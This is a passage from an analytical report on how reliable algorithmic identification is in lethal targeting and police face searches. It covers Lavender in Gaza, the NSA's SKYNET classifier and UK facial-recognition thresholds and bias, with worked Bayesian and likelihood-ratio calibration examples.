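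Some families and survivors say the military attacked the wrong people. The relatives of two Trinidadians have sued, saying the men were returning home from farm work in Venezuela. In another lawsuit, Ecuadorian fishermen say drones destroyed their boat north of the Galápagos on 17 March 2026. Sellers (2026), in *The Fishermen Who Survived Trump’s Boat War Are Taking Him to Court*, writes that the Ecuadorian coast guard had boarded the boat at about five that morning, found no drugs and let it go, about eight hours before the attack. Human Rights Watch interviewed the crew and found ship-tracking data that placed the coast guard's patrol boat near theirs that morning. The data support the crew's account of the inspection but do not establish who flew the drones. Sellers suggests that the attack may have been part of a covert CIA programme, separate from the strikes the military announces.

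Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that a boat strike on 30 November was the 73rd the military has disclosed, and that the campaign has killed at least 246 people. Southern Command cited "confirmed intelligence" that the boat was trafficking drugs, but gave no names or nationalities and did not say whether there were drugs aboard. In May the Pentagon's inspector general began reviewing whether the military had followed its usual targeting process, according to Finley (2026), in *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America*. The review will not consider whether the strikes are legal, and it has no announced completion date. On 30 September a federal judge ordered the government to give him the secret opinion so that he can decide whether to release it, according to ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk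 of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), a press release from one of the plaintiffs. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians worldwide in 2025, a count that excludes everyone who died on the boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

### Lavender, as Israeli officers described it

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published in April 2024. The investigation, Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in Gaza.

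In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Before the military approved such a strike, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior commander, find his address and establish that he was at home. After Hamas led the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, the military decided to allow such strikes on every member of Hamas's armed wing, however junior. It had never routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were, so it used Lavender to try to identify them.

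Lavender's scores were based on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine that uses photographs, phone contacts, social media connections and information from the battlefield. At its peak, Lavender listed about 37,000 people, though the total depended on the score threshold. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that they were pressured to find more targets ("They really shouted at us") and that on days when they ran short, they attacked people with lower scores.

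At first, officers used the list only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had picked and found that it was right about their links to Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The military then gave officers sweeping permission to adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was a man.

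That check would catch a phone passed from a militant to his wife but not one passed to his brother. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged people using a device that had once belonged to a militant. It also flagged relatives of militants, police officers whose communications resembled those of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. When the tracking program "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers that a listed man had gone home, they did not always confirm that he was still there, and several times they bombed the house when he was out.

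Some officers defended this way of working. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander, but that for a junior militant officers had to accept the margin of error. Both arguments depend on the margin of error being known. The second also leaves out the neighbours and families. Two sources said the military allowed the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior man on the list.

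### The denial, and the dispute over 20 seconds

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a response to The Guardian, it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database", not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that he meets the legal definition, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the likely harm to civilians.

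The military's claim that no such system exists is hard to believe, because Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The lecturer also stressed that people make the final decisions, which matches the rest of the military's statement. But that statement describes what the rules require, and the officers complained about what happened in practice.

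Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, makes the same point and notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He thinks careful review was implausible at the speed of the early bombing, when the air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. But if perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, as he estimates, each would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as 20 seconds. The figures also come from the first days of the war, before the military reportedly gave blanket approval for Lavender's lists. A former military lawyer replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had put too much faith in unnamed sources.

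A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its sister system Gospel took between three minutes and five hours, which contradicts the idea that every target got a 20-second review but does not vindicate the military. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people told the Post that this fell to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops attacked people with no corroboration at all, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

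These accounts may describe different units and different weeks. Rough arithmetic shows why a hurried military would be tempted to shorten the reviews. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were working at any moment, they could have reviewed all 37,000 people in about two hours at 20 seconds each, or in less than a day at three minutes each. At five hours each, the reviews would have taken eleven weeks.

Three minutes would not have been enough either without new information to review. The Post's sources said that soldiers got live photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some of the soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that these people were still active in Hamas. The soldiers were using a face match, which was good evidence of a man's identity, as if it also showed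 what he did.

Senior commanders were in a worse position than analysts to judge a recommendation. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but according to the Post, the reports for senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "I'm not even sure the person preparing the report knew the difference," one former official said.

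RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge any of these claims unless the military opens its systems to them, which still seems right. Sources who spoke to two separate news organisations support the claims that scores were used and checks were loosened. The 20-second figure has much less support and was probably typical of only some officers.

### What "10 per cent error" could mean

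The best-known figure about Lavender is its 10 per cent error rate. Taken at face value, this would mean about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there.

The 10 per cent figure must be the share of people on Lavender's list who were wrongly flagged, because Abraham describes a check of people Lavender had already selected. It cannot be the share of all people unconnected to Hamas who were wrongly flagged. In a population of 2.3 million, that would have put more than 200,000 innocent people on the list, several times its total length.

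The 10 per cent error rate is a rough estimate. If the staff checked 300 people and found that 10 per cent had been wrongly identified, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. This assumes that the sample was random, as the sources said, and that the threshold did not change afterwards, but B. said it did. People with lower scores look less like known militants, so the error rate among them was presumably higher than 10 per cent, but nobody has published a figure.

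A bigger problem is how the staff decided who was really a member. Abraham's sources do not describe what evidence the staff used. If they checked the same phone records that had produced the score, they would have tended to repeat the machine's mistakes and count them as correct. They also checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk or policeman on its payroll is affiliated with it in some sense. One of the officers asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or a former member, counts as an operative. Depending on the answers, the same sample could have shown an error rate well above or below 10 per cent.

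The figure also seems to cover only the role classification, and an attack can go wrong even when the classification is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of the people listed were militants and that the intended target was in the house in 80 per cent of strikes. If these errors are unrelated, only 72 per cent of strikes would hit a house with a listed militant inside. The real figure for presence is unknown, as is the number of listed people the military attacked, so nobody outside the military can calculate from the 10 per cent how many people were wrongly killed.

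### Known leaders in the Iran war

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the best-documented use of AI to find people was in Israel's search for Iranian leaders to kill. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) reports that US and Israeli commanders divided up the targets beforehand, and that Israel took on killing Iran's leaders. Israeli officials, speaking anonymously, described a new, classified AI platform that searches hacked data from street cameras, payment systems, internet hubs and other sources for clues to where those leaders are and how they live. By late March, the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior officials killed, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

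Khamenei's identity and role were already known. For a target like him, the uncertainty is whether he is at the place being attacked, and the intelligence on that was often very good. Israel had followed the meetings of Khamenei's inner circle for most of a year, and it moved up the opening strike when it learned that a meeting planned for the evening would take place that morning. In the shorter war of June 2025, it had redirected missiles in flight as a commander walked from his office to a nearby apartment. The officials' descriptions don't show how much of this was due to the AI platform and how much to spies and hackers.

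It sometimes failed. In early March, Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of members of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, to be meeting. They were meeting online and were unharmed. An Israeli defence official later said the aim was to stop the meeting, not to kill the members. The count of 250 is also the military's own, and it excludes mistakes and the other people in the buildings. The strike on Khamenei's compound reportedly also killed his son's wife and daughter.

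Less is known about identification on the American side. Because Israel was responsible for attacking the leaders, the Maven Smart System may have been used mainly to find missile batteries, bases and other objects. Public evidence does not show whether it also proposed individual people as targets, or how often it would have been right about them.

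## How likely is it that a flagged person is the right one?

A system that misidentifies very few of the people it examines can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the people sought are rarer than its mistakes. Estimating how likely a flagged person is to be the right one therefore requires both the system's error rates and the base rate, which is usually unknown.

### 55 million phones

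The NSA's SKYNET slides contain enough figures for a worked example. After analysts added phone numbers taken from intelligence reports about couriers, the classifier's false alarm rate fell from 0.18 per cent to 0.008 per cent, or one phone in 12,500. The cut-off was still set to miss half the couriers.

A rate of 0.008 per cent would mean about 4,400 false flags across the 55 million phones the analysts scored. The slides don't give the number of couriers in Pakistan, but suppose there were 100. The classifier would find 50 of them, so about one flag in 90 would be right. At the earlier rate of 0.18 per cent, there would be 99,000 false flags, and about one flag in 2,000 would be right.

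The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let H be the share of real couriers that the classifier flags, F the share of other phones that it flags, and b the base rate. Then:

chance that a flag is right = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The answer changes greatly with the number of couriers:

| Couriers among the 55 million phones | Flags that are right, at 0.008% false alarms | Flags that are right, at 0.18% false alarms |
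|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 880 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |

Even at the better rate, half the flags would be right only if there were about 8,800 couriers, which seems far too many for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. (The 10 per cent error reported for Lavender is already a share of the people on the list, so it needs no such conversion.)

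A list that is right one time in 90 can still be useful. Someone picking phones at random would find a courier once in 550,000 tries, so a flagged phone is about 6,000 times more likely to be a courier's than a random one. That may well justify an hour of an analyst's time, but it is far too weak to justify an arrest or a strike.

More evidence can raise the chance that a flagged person is the right one, if it is independent of the classifier. Suppose analysts check every flagged phone against a separate source that confirms 90 per cent of real couriers and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of everyone else. That leaves 45 couriers and 440 other people, so about one in 11 of the remaining flags is right. After a second source of the same quality, just under half are right, and after a third, about 89 per cent. But an analyst who finds a flagged phone's movements suspicious adds very little evidence,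 because the classifier flagged the phone partly for its movements.

### How much the test could show

The 0.008 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight false alarms among 100,000 random phones. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 16 in 100,000, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 false flags in the whole population.

The hit rate is much less certain, because the analysts had only seven known couriers' phones. If a test finds three or four of the seven, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. The seven may also have shared habits that other couriers lacked. According to one slide, the al-Qaeda phones fall into two groups, for local and remote communications, and the phones in each group mostly cluster together. A classifier trained on six such phones may easily find the seventh and still miss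 couriers who work differently.

Another measure on the same slides suggests how noisy the test was. The analysts averaged 1/rank across the hidden couriers, so a higher average is better. When they added the new training examples, the false alarm rate improved 22-fold, but this average got worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With seven couriers, a single courier's slip from second place to fourth would be enough to cause that drop.

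The best-known criticism of the programme appeared in 2016 on the technology news site Ars Technica, where Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". As Popular Science quotes him, he objected that the assessment would be worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records it was trained on. The agency seems not to have done this with the couriers, since according to the slides the analysts hid each one before trying to find it. But there is no mention in the slides of hiding any of the ordinary phones. If the classifier had been trained on those 100,000 phones as examples of innocent ones, it would raise fewer false alarms on them than on the other 54.9 million. Ball's milder criticism in SC Magazine applies whether or not the analysts hid any ordinary phones. He called the random forest a good algorithm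 but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

In the analysts' check on the full population, the agency was already monitoring six of the 100 highest-scoring phones, compared with an average of 0.13 in a random selection of 100. This is a 46-fold improvement, as the analysts said, but the slides don't report any monitoring of the other 94 phones. The 0.13 figure seems to imply that the agency was monitoring about 70,000 Pakistani phones at the time.

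The slides name one high scorer, Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and label him a member of al-Qaeda. The top-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was probably his. Ars Technica calls the result bizarre and points out that Zaidan often travelled to dangerous areas to interview insurgents. In phone records alone, such a reporter will look a lot like a courier. Whether flagging him was a mistake depends on the category. He did meet people in al-Qaeda, so he would belong on a list of people who might lead the agency to the group's leaders, but that doesn't make him a member.

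It is not publicly known whether anyone died because of the list. Ars Technica suggested that the program might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". It cited a former director of the NSA and CIA, who had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark is evidence that the United States used phone records to choose targets, but not that it used these scores. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed Ars Technica's suggestion. The slides support the sceptics, since they describe preliminary results, state that much remains to be done, and never mention strikes. An agency hunting al-Qaeda's leaders also has a good reason to follow a courier instead of killing him, as the CIA did in its search for Osama bin Laden. Mic's *The NSA's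 Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* says that it is unknown whether a person reviewed the results or what happened to them afterwards, and the public evidence still does not answer either question.

### One face among 19 million

In a face search, the other people in the gallery play the part of the ordinary phones. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites Apple's claim that a random stranger has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone with their face. At the same error rate, the number of false matches in a police search depends on the size of the gallery:

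| Photographs in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 12 million | 12 | almost 100% |
| 19 million | 19 | almost 100% |

The gallery in the last row is about the size of the UK's Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its software. If the culprit is in the gallery and matches, he is one of about 20 people above the threshold, so a detective who knows only that someone passed it should be about 5 per cent sure that this person is the culprit. The ranking helps, since the right person usually scores highest. The table also counts every photograph as a different person, but police often hold several pictures of the same person, so the false matches may come from fewer than 19 people.

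If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is the wrong person. In a search without a threshold, the chance that the top candidate is right therefore can't be higher than the chance that the culprit is in the gallery. If police have photographs of 40 per cent of the people they search for, at least 60 per cent of the top candidates are innocent, however good the algorithm is.

Detectives can reduce false matches by searching fewer people. Suppose they know a thief used one of 5,000 staff passes. At one false match per million comparisons, searching those 5,000 faces would produce a false match only once in 200 searches. But the search would miss a thief who had borrowed someone else's pass, so a smaller search helps only if there is good reason to think it includes the right person.

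### What the best algorithms achieve

One false match per million comparisons is a poor rate by current standards. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains how NIST compares submitted algorithms. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in every 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery return somebody, then counts how many people inside the gallery the algorithm misses. In a gallery of 12 million, that rate equals one false match per four billion comparisons.

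Algorithms miss very few people at error rates like this. The French company Idemia scored 99.88 per cent in a gallery of 12 million mugshots in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15 per cent the following year, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one of 12 million people, but gave no error rates for them. It said that its errors in visa photograph searches had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

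The base rate still matters at this level of accuracy. Suppose an algorithm finds 99.88 per cent of the people who are in the gallery and wrongly returns a match in 0.3 per cent of searches for people who are not. If half the searches are for people in the gallery, 99.7 per cent of its matches are right. If only one search in 100 is for someone in the gallery, 77 per cent of matches are right. If police scan a crowd in which one passer-by in 10,000 is on the list, only about 3 per cent are right. A list of wanted people would normally be much smaller than 12 million, which would lower the number of false matches, but the system would also scan many thousands of faces a day.

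Grother says that a face search will succeed every time if police use a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. The limits on age and image quality are now wide. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people. Given a 2014 photograph of him in profile, current algorithms ranked him first, with a high score.

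Outside the limits, a poor photograph often lowers the score of the right person, but Grother shows that it can also raise the scores of strangers. In one example, an image of 32 by 24 pixels gave the wrong face a high score. Turning the head to the side also increased both false matches and misses. A threshold chosen on good photographs may therefore flag more innocent people when the probe is a blurry frame from a shop camera.

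Old photographs mainly cause searches to miss the right person. A search without a threshold then puts a stranger at the top of its results, so the miss affects that stranger too. Grother reports that, among people first photographed in their early teens, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a US company, missed 15.5 per cent of the women and 22.3 per cent of the men ten years later.

Better cameras won't prevent false matches between close relatives. Identical twins tend to score as if they were the same person, and siblings can also score highly. Some apparent false matches in NIST's mugshot tests are actually correct, because the records contain one person under two names.

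### Raising the threshold in Britain

The National Physical Laboratory tested the older Cognitec algorithm behind the Police National Database at five thresholds, using 180,000 gallery photographs:

| Threshold | Searches for absent people that returned someone | Found, of people in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
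| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The Home Office won't say which threshold police use, but it says that at that threshold the algorithm found over 99 per cent of the people who were in the gallery. In this table, that rate points to a threshold of 0.80 or lower.

The real gallery is about 105 times as large as the laboratory's. If false matches grew in proportion, a threshold of 0.80 would return somebody in about 94 per cent of searches for absent people, and 0.85 in about 19 per cent. At 0.90, the laboratory found no false matches in 3,914 such searches, but a true rate of 0.08 per cent could have produced the same result, and by the same scaling that rate would become about 8 per cent on the full gallery. The searches also used repeated photographs of just 401 people, so they provide less evidence than searches for 3,914 different people would.

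Police searches seem to return potential matches less often than the extrapolation suggests. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey cite documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which show that 56 per cent of searches returned potential matches at the setting then in use. The rate may be lower because police probe images are worse than the laboratory's mostly sharp, front-facing photographs and so score lower against everyone.

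According to the documents, the council ordered a higher threshold in September 2024, after an earlier review found that the system made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches with potential matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month. At the 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office reports, the higher threshold would have reduced the number with potential matches from 14,000 to about 3,500.

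How much the forces lost depends on how many of the lost leads were right. If the new threshold was about 0.90 and police photographs were as good as the laboratory's, the threshold would have kept 92 per cent of the true matches. In that case, no more than about 15 of the original 56 leads per 100 searches could have been right, and the forces were mostly complaining about losing false leads. If the photographs were much worse, the higher threshold may have removed many true matches too. To find out, the forces would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were right.

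The council's documents said that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury after such a search, as his solicitor describes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould).

### Who gets wrongly flagged

The laboratory's average of 2.7 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 hides large differences. These are its false positive rates by ethnicity and sex:

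| Person in the probe | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

The rate also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for people over 41.

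Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from the first column, where the figure for white women probably represents about one search. The ratio is 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true false-positive rate at 0.80 could be from about 5 to 15 per cent.

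These differences change how likely a match is to be right. If one search in ten is for someone in the laboratory's gallery, a match at a threshold of 0.80 would be right about 99 per cent of the time for a white woman and about 53 per cent of the time for a Black woman. An officer who sees the same score for both cannot know this unless the display accounts for it.

One reason for such gaps is that an algorithm may score people in some groups as more alike than people in others. Grother shows results for one algorithm comparing pairs of different men aged 20 to 35, with a single threshold meant to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. Pairs of Polish men falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of Ghanaian men about once in 1,550. Men from different parts of the world hardly ever matched. So the risk to an innocent person depends heavily on how many people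 like the culprit are in the gallery.

The gaps can be even wider in searches. In another of Grother's charts, a threshold meant to give false positives in one search in 500 gave a rate of one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

A wrong candidate is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe. The National Physical Laboratory estimated which groups the wrong top candidates would come from if police searched for people who were not in the gallery, and those people had the same demographic mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates but about 1 per cent of arrests, and Asian men 27 per cent but 7 per cent of arrests. The actual shares will differ because the test gallery held equal numbers from each group, and the real one surely does not. The laboratory also found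 that the mix of people police search for can affect the result more than the algorithm's bias does.

Raising the threshold shrinks the gap between ethnic groups in false positives but can create a gap in misses. At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm matched nobody wrongly, but it found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the gallery, 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people.

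A better algorithm can avoid much of this trade-off. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it made no mistakes of either kind on the same photographs at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. Group differences appeared only outside that range. At 7,727, for example, the algorithm found 95 per cent of the Black men and 90 per cent of the Black women. But the test again used good photographs and a gallery about a hundredth the size of the real one. The range of error-free thresholds is likely to be narrower in police use, and it may disappear if the photographs are poor enough.

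### When several claims must all be true

So far the question has been whether one claim is right. A strike usually depends on several. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that a man is a militant, 90 per cent sure that he is the one holding a certain phone, and 90 per cent sure that the phone is at a certain address. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that a militant is at the address is:

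0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

If an identification depends on three independent claims, each 90 per cent likely to be right, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. To be 90 per cent sure that all three are right, analysts would need to be about 96.5 per cent sure of each. With seven claims at 90 per cent each, it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong.

The errors are often not independent. If analysts attributed the phone to the wrong man, they may have misjudged both his role and his whereabouts, since both came from the phone. When errors tend to occur together, the chance that everything is right is higher than if they were independent, because fewer cases contain an error. With three links at 90 per cent, it can be as high as 90 per cent if all the errors fall in the same cases, or as low as 70 per cent if they never coincide. The proper calculation uses the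 probability of each link given that the earlier ones hold, such as the probability that the man is at the address if he is a militant and does carry the phone.

The steps in a chain of inference are easy to mistake for corroborating evidence. Two independent witnesses who both say that a man is a militant make that claim more likely. A phone signal from his house does not, however accurate it is, because civilians go home too. But a screen may show a role score, a phone match and a location side by side as three green ticks, and a commander could easily read them as three reasons to believe the same claim.

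A conclusion that depends on several steps can also never be more certain than the least certain step. If a SKYNET flag had a one in 90 chance of being right, and analysts were 90 per cent sure who had the phone and 90 per cent sure where he was, the chance of finding a courier at the address would be about one in 110. Being certain about both the phone and the location would only raise that chance to one in 90.

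## How can a score be turned into an honest probability?

The calculations so far used known error rates, but a detective usually has only a score, such as the 93 in Robert Dillon's case, and needs to know how strongly it points to one man. Calibration estimates this by checking how often the same score comes up for pairs of photographs of known people.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A laboratory first collects two sets of face pairs, one in which both pictures show the same person and one in which they show different people. The pictures should resemble those in the case. If the probe is a frame from a shop camera and the gallery holds mugshots, the laboratory needs camera frames paired with mugshots. It then runs all the pairs through the version of the algorithm that the police used and records the scores.

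It then estimates how common each score is in each set. Dividing one frequency by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

LR(s) = P(score s, if same person) / P(score s, if different people)

Suppose 4 per cent of same-person pairs score about 0.6, and 0.004 per cent of different-person pairs do. The likelihood ratio for a score of 0.6 is then 1,000, meaning that score is 1,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, adds that this should be true in the case at hand, not just on average.

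The ratio measures only the evidence in the two pictures. To find how likely it is that they show the same man, the detective also needs the odds before the comparison:

odds after = odds before × LR

If the odds were 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same ratio raises the probability to 99.9 per cent. A laboratory that knows nothing about the rest of the case can therefore report the ratio but not the probability. The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes a move from statements such as "it is a match" to likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends.

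### One search of a million faces

In a search, many people compete to be the answer and at most one of them can be right. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic Identification*, derive a formula for DNA databases that works for any search producing a likelihood ratio for each person. Let πᵢ be the probability before the search that person i is the culprit, and rᵢ that person's likelihood ratio. Then:

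P(person i is the culprit) = rᵢπᵢ / (r₀π₀ + r₁π₁ + … + r_Nπ_N)

The term π₀ is the probability that the culprit is not in the database. Its ratio, r₀, is 1 because the other ratios each compare a person with a stranger, and if the culprit is absent, everyone in the database is a stranger.

Suppose there is an even chance that the culprit is in a gallery of one million people, each equally likely beforehand to be the culprit. The top candidate has a likelihood ratio of one million, and everyone else's is close to zero.

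| Possible answer | Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top candidate | 1 in 2 million | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Any of the other 999,999 | Almost 50% in total | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Nobody in this gallery | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The top candidate is as likely to be innocent as guilty. The search has ruled out everyone else in the gallery but nobody outside it. If the software left "nobody in this gallery" off the list of possible answers, the same formula would calculate that the top candidate was almost certainly guilty.

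A stronger match, with a ratio of ten million, would raise the probability to 91 per cent. But if there was only a 10 per cent chance that the culprit was in the gallery, a ratio of one million would give the top candidate a probability of 10 per cent.

The top candidate's probability also depends on the other candidates' scores. If the second and third candidates each had a ratio of 500,000, it would fall from one half to one third. Scott O'Connell, who apparently never saw the other candidates' scores, could not have done this calculation.

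The people in the gallery don't have to start out equally likely. If living 300 miles from the crime makes the top candidate a tenth as likely as the average person in the gallery, his probability in the example falls to about 9 per cent. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and two careful detectives may choose differently. Leaving them out is also a choice, because it treats everyone as equally likely.

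Slooten and Meester also discuss a US working group's proposal to divide a person's ratio by the size of the database and pursue the lead only if the result is large. In the example, the result is 1, even though the search has raised the top candidate's probability from one in two million to one half. That result could be mistaken for a lack of evidence against him. The search hasn't changed the probability that the culprit is somewhere in the gallery. With equal starting probabilities, a search raises that probability only if the average ratio across the whole gallery is above 1.

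### Fitting the curve

Counting scores becomes unreliable at the top of the scale, because strangers rarely score that high. Edakoth and colleagues used photographs of 2,091 people, who form about 2.2 million pairs, to find the threshold at which an algorithm wrongly matches one pair in a million. At that rate, only about two pairs of strangers should score above the threshold.

Laboratories therefore fit a curve to all the scores. The usual method, logistic regression, assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with the score:

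log₁₀ LR(s) = a + b × s

If a is −3 and b is 10, a score of 0.3 has a ratio of 1, and each further 0.1 multiplies the ratio by ten. The fitting procedure finds the a and b that make the known answers most probable. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) explains, for the identification of writers, that the procedure first turns each score into a probability and then into odds. Those odds depend on the mix of same-person and different-person pairs in the data. If there were nine different-person pairs for each same-person pair, the laboratory must multiply the odds by nine to get the likelihood ratio.

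Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence for a match, so it doesn't need a straight line. Suppose six pairs, ordered from lowest score to highest, are different, different, same, different, same and same. The third pair matches but scores lower than the fourth, which doesn't, so the method pools the two and gives each a probability of one half. The six probabilities become 0, 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. This is the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) shows that a version of it gives optimal likelihood ratios for any prior probability. The prior is used only at the end, in Bayes' rule.

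The example also shows that the method can exaggerate, since it makes a match certain at a high score based on only two pairs. Logistic regression can exaggerate too, because its line extends beyond the highest score tested. Geradts therefore puts upper and lower limits on his ratios.

### Testing the result

The laboratory should then test the calibration on people it did not use in the fit. One way is to draw a reliability diagram, in which testers group the claims by stated probability and plot the share of each group that were true. If the shares match the stated probabilities, for example if eight in ten of the claims given 80 per cent were true, the points lie on the diagonal.

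The Brier score summarises the errors as the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A 90 per cent claim scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25. A poor Brier score may mean that the stated probabilities are wrong or that the algorithm cannot tell the faces apart.

Forensic scientists often use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which tests likelihood ratios directly:

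Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, scores 1. Confident mistakes carry large penalties. The penalty for giving two strangers a ratio of 2 is 1.6, and for a ratio of 1,000 it is about 10.

Testers can measure how much of the log likelihood ratio cost comes from poor calibration by refitting the ratios with PAV, using the true answers. Refitting removes the calibration error, and what remains comes from the algorithm's inability to tell people apart. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* and found values for face comparison from 0.12 to 1.66. At the upper end, a court would have done better with no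 evidence. They could not establish what counts as a good value, because researchers use such different test images.

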